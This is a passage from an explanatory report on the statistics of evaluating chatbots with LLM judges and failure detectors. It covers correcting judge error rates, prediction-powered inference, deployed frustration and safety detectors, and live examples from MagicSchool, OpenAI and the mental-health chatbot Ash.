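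Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines this uncertainty with the sampling error in the judged responses. The next table shows the resulting standard error of the corrected pass rate for the same judge on 1,000 responses. The last column is for a developer who skips the judge and has people label 873 of the assistant's own responses.

| True pass rate | Judge's rates from 40 failures and 833 valid items | From 453 failures and 5,520 valid items | 873 human labels, no judge |
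|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 80% | 8.1 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 7.2 | 1.7 |

With 40 labelled failures and a true pass rate of 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 96%. The interval around the raw figure of 91.8% would have been much narrower but centred too high. The number of labelled failures matters most when the assistant is bad, because the judge's recall then affects more of its responses. A developer who can label 873 responses to evaluate one assistant would do far better to label that assistant's own responses.

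Lee and colleagues show that the correction can beat human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If a judge gets the same share of passes and failures right, that share must be above about 85% for assistants that pass about half the time, where the requirement is lowest. For an assistant that fails 5% of the time, their condition requires about 96%. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of comparisons. The correction's main advantage is that a developer can reuse the labels for many assistants, if the judge's error rates stay the same.

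The correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots 100 times, each time using a different random tenth of the human labels for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores never ranked all six correctly, while corrected scores did 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, raw scores were right 86% of the time and corrected scores only 46%, because the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. When 40% of the labels were used for calibration, GPT-4.1's corrected scores were right more often than its raw scores (75% versus 61%).

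If a judge flags nothing, the formula gives a failure share of zero or less, regardless of the true share. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent, where the check passed every conversation, so no correction could have recovered the 23 defects.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall score without dividing by J. The judge grades all of an assistant's responses, and people grade a random sample of them. The method then adds the average difference between the human grades and the judge's grades on that sample to the judge's overall score. Suppose a judge passes 92% of 10,000 responses. On a random 500 of them, it passes 93% and people pass 81%. The judge's pass rate is 12 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 92 − 12 = 80%.

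The same estimate can be written as the human result plus an adjustment, 81 + (92 − 93). PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes very unstable.

The method gains little from a weak judge, though. For the judge with r = 0.25 and f = 0.04 and an assistant that passes 80% of the time, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones is about 0.09. Even with unlimited judged responses, 500 human labels would then give an estimate only about as precise as 550 human labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if this squared correlation is at least 0.4,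 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not apply the method with fewer than 15 human labels.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations of numeric scores, the risk of a false finding from raw judge scores was highest when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect" by several common measures. This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

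Adding failures to a test set biases prediction-powered inference, which needs the labelled sample to have the same share of failures as the responses it corrects. If a developer labelled 250 failed and 250 acceptable responses instead of a random 500, the lenient judge would pass 85.5% of them and people would pass 50%. Subtracting this 35.5-point difference from a judged pass rate of 91.8% gives 56.3%, but the true rate is 80%. Weighting the sample to match the real share of failures would fix this. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs no such weights, because r and f do not depend on the failure share.

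Correcting a judge's flag rate for its errors gives a good estimate of the true failure rate only if the judge's recall was measured on the same kind of failures. Zephyr flagged 213 of the 851 original MultiWOZ dialogues, with a false-alarm rate of 24.4%. Its recall was 88.7% on failures that GPT-4 created by rewriting dialogues. A developer who used that recall in the correction would estimate that 1.0% of the original dialogues failed, whereas 4.7% were labeled as failures. Using the rewritten failures would therefore make both the judge and the booking system look better than they were.

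### When the judge's errors differ between assistants

Reusing one set of error rates assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every assistant. Fiedler tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate on the biology questions. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge and error rates estimated only from Qwen's answers.

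| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Correct answers that the judge accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejected | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw judged accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |

The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's, so the raw scores put the models in the wrong order. The correction then divided the difference between the scores by Qwen's J of 0.38, which nearly tripled it. The 95% interval for the corrected difference, from −49.3 to −19.4 points, excluded zero, so the wrong order appeared statistically significant. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, before and after correction.

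Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ with labels for both models ranked them correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead, at about 15 points. Across the two judges and two label budgets, three of its four intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each assistant, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. In biology, a developer would have seen the problem in advance from these figures. But good figures don't rule the problem out. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

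These examples come from exam questions, but Li found the same problem when comparing successive versions of coding agents. Suppose the judge's error rates change between versions, and this shifts the new version's judged pass rate by two points. Without a correction, the comparison is off by those two points plus the amount by which the judge shrinks the real difference. The correction reverses the shrinking but also divides the two points by J, which makes them 9.5 points if J is 0.21. The correction does the most harm when the versions are close, because there is little shrinking to reverse. Across Li's version pairs, correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

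The judges also consistently accepted a larger share of failed code from more capable agents on the same tasks, perhaps because better agents write more convincing mistakes. If this year's agent is more capable than last year's, recall measured on last year's failures would be too high for it, and the correction would understate how often it fails. Li recommends having people check current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. Adding the judge's labels to the human labels on 80 such tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, so nearly all the information came from the human labels.

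## What deployed detectors and real user conversations show

Frustrated users often repeat themselves or give up without saying that anything is wrong. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied a booking and reception system whose live frustration detector searched each user message for swear words, insults and other openly negative words. Three in-house experts labelled 555 conversations from one week in 2024, all from the two parts of the service most prone to frustration. They judged the user to be frustrated in about a third of the conversations, and the detector caught about 1% of those.

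The detector's precision was 100%, but the published scores imply that it flagged only one conversation, correctly. Users were frustrated in about 183 conversations, so catching one gives the published F1 of 0.01, while catching two would give 0.02.

The next table compares the keyword list with other detectors on the same conversations. The last two columns show the accuracy and precision each detector would have in a service where 5% of users are frustrated, if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

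| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy at 5% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 95% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 28% | 51% | 67% | 71% | 10% |
| Classifier using signs of breakdown | 46% | 7% | 78% | 77% | 91% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 17% | 74% | 87% | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 66% | 3% | 92% | 87% | 95% | 54% |
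| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 96% | 16% | 75% | 88% | 85% | 24% |

At 5%, the keyword list would be ten points more accurate than Llama, even though Llama would catch nearly every frustrated user and the list would catch almost none. A company that checked only accuracy would have no reason to replace the list.

The models are from 2024, so their ranking is out of date. The 96% recall is still striking, because Zephyr and Mistral detected only 30% to 38% of the natural failures in MultiWOZ. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are much stronger models, and they also read the whole conversation, including the user's reactions. When they were given only the user's last message and no examples, their macro-F1 fell by about 20 points, to 0.67 and 0.63. Users of this system typed or spoke about three words at a time, so a single message seldom contained much evidence.

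A detector trained on laboratory conversations worked poorly on these users. One model that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested was trained on EmoWOZ, a set of Wizard-of-Oz dialogues with emotion labels. Given the last message, it caught 52% of the frustrated conversations and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. Real users often asked for a human, which people in EmoWOZ almost never did, and repeated themselves two to four times as often. They also needed the appointment, while people in a laboratory could accept a mistake and move on to the next task.

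The prompted LLMs raised many false alarms in long negotiations, where a user who turns down several time slots may be content, and they did poorly on conversations of up to three turns. The same model could therefore have a different recall and false-alarm rate on a service with a different mix of conversations. The labels are also uncertain, because the three experts agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48) before they settled their disagreements.

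### When users report their own dissatisfaction

Those experts judged frustration from the same text the detectors used. Saito and colleagues had labels from the ChatGPT users themselves, but a user's next message does not always show dissatisfaction. One user who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick disliked the answer but wrote only "5 more".

GPT-5.1 judged whether each of these next messages came from a dissatisfied user. Its area under the precision-recall curve was between 18.9% and 26.1%, depending on the prompt and on which messages it read. An uninformative detector would get 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying response. BERT-small, a far smaller model that Saito and colleagues trained on about 490 of the 824 messages, reached about 33%. But the comparison favored BERT-small, because it gave each message a probability instead of a yes or no, and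 some of its training messages came from the same conversations as its test messages.

The area does not reveal GPT-5.1's recall. The prompt asked for a label of 0 or 1, and for such labels the common average-precision method gives:

area = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × failure share

A detector that catches 30% of dissatisfied messages and wrongly flags 8% of the others would score about 26%, and so would one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 53% of the others.

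The next table uses the formula to put earlier results on the same scale, at a failure share of 17.8%. It assumes that Saito and colleagues scored GPT-5.1's labels in this way.

| Detector | Failures | Who labelled them | Recall | False-alarm rate | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Natural, MultiWOZ | Outsiders | 37.5% | 24.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | Natural, ChatGPT | The users | unknown | unknown | 19–26% |
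| Zephyr | Written by GPT-4, MultiWOZ | Outsiders | 88.7% | 24.4% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Natural, booking and reception | Outsiders | 96% | 17% | 54% |

The failure share is the same in every row, so it cannot explain the differences. GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than Zephyr, but its score for detecting ChatGPT users' dissatisfaction was little better than Zephyr's score on the natural failures in MultiWOZ. It was also much worse than Zephyr's score on GPT-4's rewrites.

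Synthetic failures are probably easier to detect, but this comparison does not prove it, because GPT-5.1 read at most two messages while Zephyr read the whole dialogue. Users' own reports also include dissatisfaction that no reader could have noticed. GPT-4o's score shows that a prompted LLM can find natural failures when it has the whole conversation and the failures are visible enough for outsiders to label.

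Saito and colleagues dropped 50 of 157 English dialogues from their test because the user left right after the response they disliked, so there was no message to classify. A deployed detector that relies on users' reactions would miss all of these users.

Most failures may be silent. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible. If these labels are right, a monitor that relies on user complaints would miss most failures.

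The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to complain about the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers. The labels have no human benchmark. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations in a trial, although two LLMs can make the same mistakes.

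### Too many flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, had the opposite problem to the keyword list. It uses LLM judges, which it calls evaluators, to find responses that should lead to a change in its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that these evaluators flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million checks over six months. A second LLM judge re-examined every flag and did not confirm 94% of them.

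The second judge may have missed real failures, as many LLM judges do, so the 94% is only an estimate of the share of false alarms. But some of the flags were clearly wrong. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and staff spent time working out that the answers had not got worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted, and they chose a judge model separately for each evaluator. For 16 of the 21 evaluators, they also ran the same judge three to five times and flagged a response only if every run failed it.

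Each of these changes could make an evaluator miss real failures, so they used two test sets. The first, a benchmark of 2,482 responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to difficult synthetic prompts, measures how often the evaluators flag a response. The second contains 570 severe synthetic failures, each with an obvious violation for one evaluator to catch. An evaluator that never flagged anything would look ideal on the first set but catch none of the failures in the second.

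| All 21 evaluators on the benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Before the changes, the median evaluator flagged only 1.9% of responses, and two evaluators, one for shallow answers and one for AI-style writing, produced 61% of all flags. But when real failures are this rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are real failures.

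The later evaluators found more failures with far fewer flags. This may be partly because Rohlfs and colleagues had also made nine evaluators stricter about the failures that mattered most to them. Differences in checking may also have contributed. For the 4,002 earlier flags, they used fixed rules to dismiss common types of false alarm and had people assess the rest, whereas people checked all 88 later flags. If the rules dismissed some real failures, the figure of 24 is too low. The drop in false alarms is far too large to be explained this way.

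Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were responses that ended abruptly or had a broken structure. These failures matter to a teacher, but they are easier to recognise than a subtly harmful answer to a distressed student.

The precision of 48.9% is also not an estimate for live use. Rohlfs and colleagues chose the final settings on the same benchmark, so the result may be too favourable. If real failures were ten times rarer in live traffic and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would be about 9%. But the benchmark consists of difficult cases, and ordinary conversations might cause fewer false alarms, which would raise that figure.

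### What 100% capture of severe failures means

After the changes, every evaluator caught all of its severe failures, up from 73.3% for the worst evaluator before them. Each evaluator had between 12 and 79 such cases. Catching 12 out of 12 gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval that starts at 73.5%, so an evaluator that misses a quarter of severe failures could still have got a perfect score by luck. For 79 out of 79, the interval starts at 95.4%.

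Even these limits assume that the cases are a fair sample and that nobody used them to choose the evaluator. But a perfect result was partly a condition of selection, because Rohlfs and colleagues accepted the four evaluators for the most critical failures only if they caught all their severe cases. The other evaluators had to catch a share that the team considered adequate.

The selection of cases also favoured the judges. People reviewed each severe failure, several LLM judges had to agree that it was one, and the team dropped cases where people and judges disagreed. This filter would have removed failures that people recognised but the judges missed. Rohlfs and colleagues exempt the student-safety and diversity cases from it, which makes those results more convincing. They describe the set as a check that obvious failures still trigger a flag and do not present the 100% as recall on all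 failures.

Requiring repeated runs to agree is a particular reason not to extend the result to subtle failures. If a single run catches a blatant failure 99% of the time, three independent runs all catch it 97% of the time. If a single run catches a subtler failure 70% of the time, three runs all catch it 34% of the time, and five runs 17%. The same model tends to repeat its judgements, so the real loss is probably smaller. For three of the critical evaluators, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%, far less than if false alarms were independent. Still, a set of blatant failures cannot show how much recall the panels lose on subtle ones.

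MagicSchool used to include random live conversations in its tests. It stopped because real failures were too rare to affect the scores, and most of the cost came from judging acceptable responses.

### Measuring very rare conversations

OpenAI has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Its October 2025 report estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rate still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

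OpenAI wrote definitions of these conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. It accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, but it publishes neither the system's recall nor its precision. Small errors matter at these rates, because a false-alarm rate of 0.07% would flag 0.07% of users even if none of them had such signs. OpenAI may have corrected for false alarms, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

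These figures count users in possible distress, not failures by ChatGPT. For failures, OpenAI reports how much less often the updated model's responses fell short of the company's standards.

| Reduction in undesired responses | Automated tests on hard cases | Estimate for live traffic | Clinicians' ratings on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
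| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | 80% | 42% |

(The first column follows from the published pass rates, such as the rise from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the previous version of GPT-5.)

Because OpenAI built the psychosis and mania test around cases that its existing models handled badly, the reduction on that test may be larger than the reduction in live traffic. The live estimate avoids this problem, and it can be right even if the detector misses many failures. A detector that catches half of the old model's failures and half of the new model's still gives the correct percentage reduction, as long as false alarms are few. But if the new model's failures are subtler, the detector will miss a larger share of them and overstate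 the improvement. Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a bad response, reaching the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases.

A model can do worse than its predecessor on a hard test but better in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares new models with their predecessors on both measures. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the hard tests but better in live traffic, and the live improvement had high statistical confidence. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the tests and slightly better live, but the live difference could easily be due to chance.

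The hard tests mostly use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly and the new model has to recover, but most live conversations do not start that way. A lower score on such a test is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that users are getting worse responses.

OpenAI's May 2026 update reports only results from tests of the first kind. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%, but OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor a new estimate for live traffic.

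### Recall in live use

A company can usually measure a live detector's precision by having people check its flags. Measuring recall also requires finding the failures that the detector missed, and few companies pay people to look for them. The November 2026 study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* describes detectors for psychologically risky chatbot responses and applies them to real conversations, including 10,066 responses from ChatGPT. It gives no recall for real conversations because the responses that people reviewed were not a representative sample.

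The makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, checked for cases their detector had missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A safety classifier had already screened them for suicide risk and self-harm. An LLM judge screened them again, and clinicians read the ones that only the judge had flagged. The clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three.

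This second search could not find cases that both the classifier and the judge had missed. Clinicians therefore also read 600 random conversations without knowing what either system had decided. Six contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, a recall of 100% (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 100%). It had also flagged five others.

The same sample allows a rough estimate of the classifier's recall, which Stamatis and colleagues do not report. Six cases in 600 suggest about 200 in 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those, its recall was about 60%. But six in 600 is also consistent with as many as 430 cases in total, in which case its recall would be about 80%, or lower if some misses were never found. The classifier's recall remained very uncertain even after clinicians had read 600 randomly chosen conversations and hundreds more that the judge had picked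 out.

A precise estimate would require reading far more conversations. If a detector's true recall is 90%, estimating it to within about ten points would take about 36 confirmed cases. Finding that many would mean reading about 3,600 random conversations at the rate found for Ash, or about 36,000 for a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000. Weighted sampling from logs can reduce that number only if the filter already finds most of the failures.

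Live conversations reveal failures that nobody would think to put in a test. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later mentioned only the code, the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources, but the classifier did not flag the message. Live use also shows how often users leave without complaining, and how a supplier's model upgrade can suddenly change a judge's verdicts.

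Live conversations rarely show why a detector missed a failure, because a missed failure may differ from a caught one in topic, length and the user's mood all at once. In an experiment, researchers can change only the assistant's last reply, as Abolghasemi and colleagues did, and see whether the detector's label changes. They can also measure recall directly, because they know which conversations failed. But that recall applies to the failures they chose or wrote. A company can find out whether it holds for its own users only by labelling conversations its detector did not flag.
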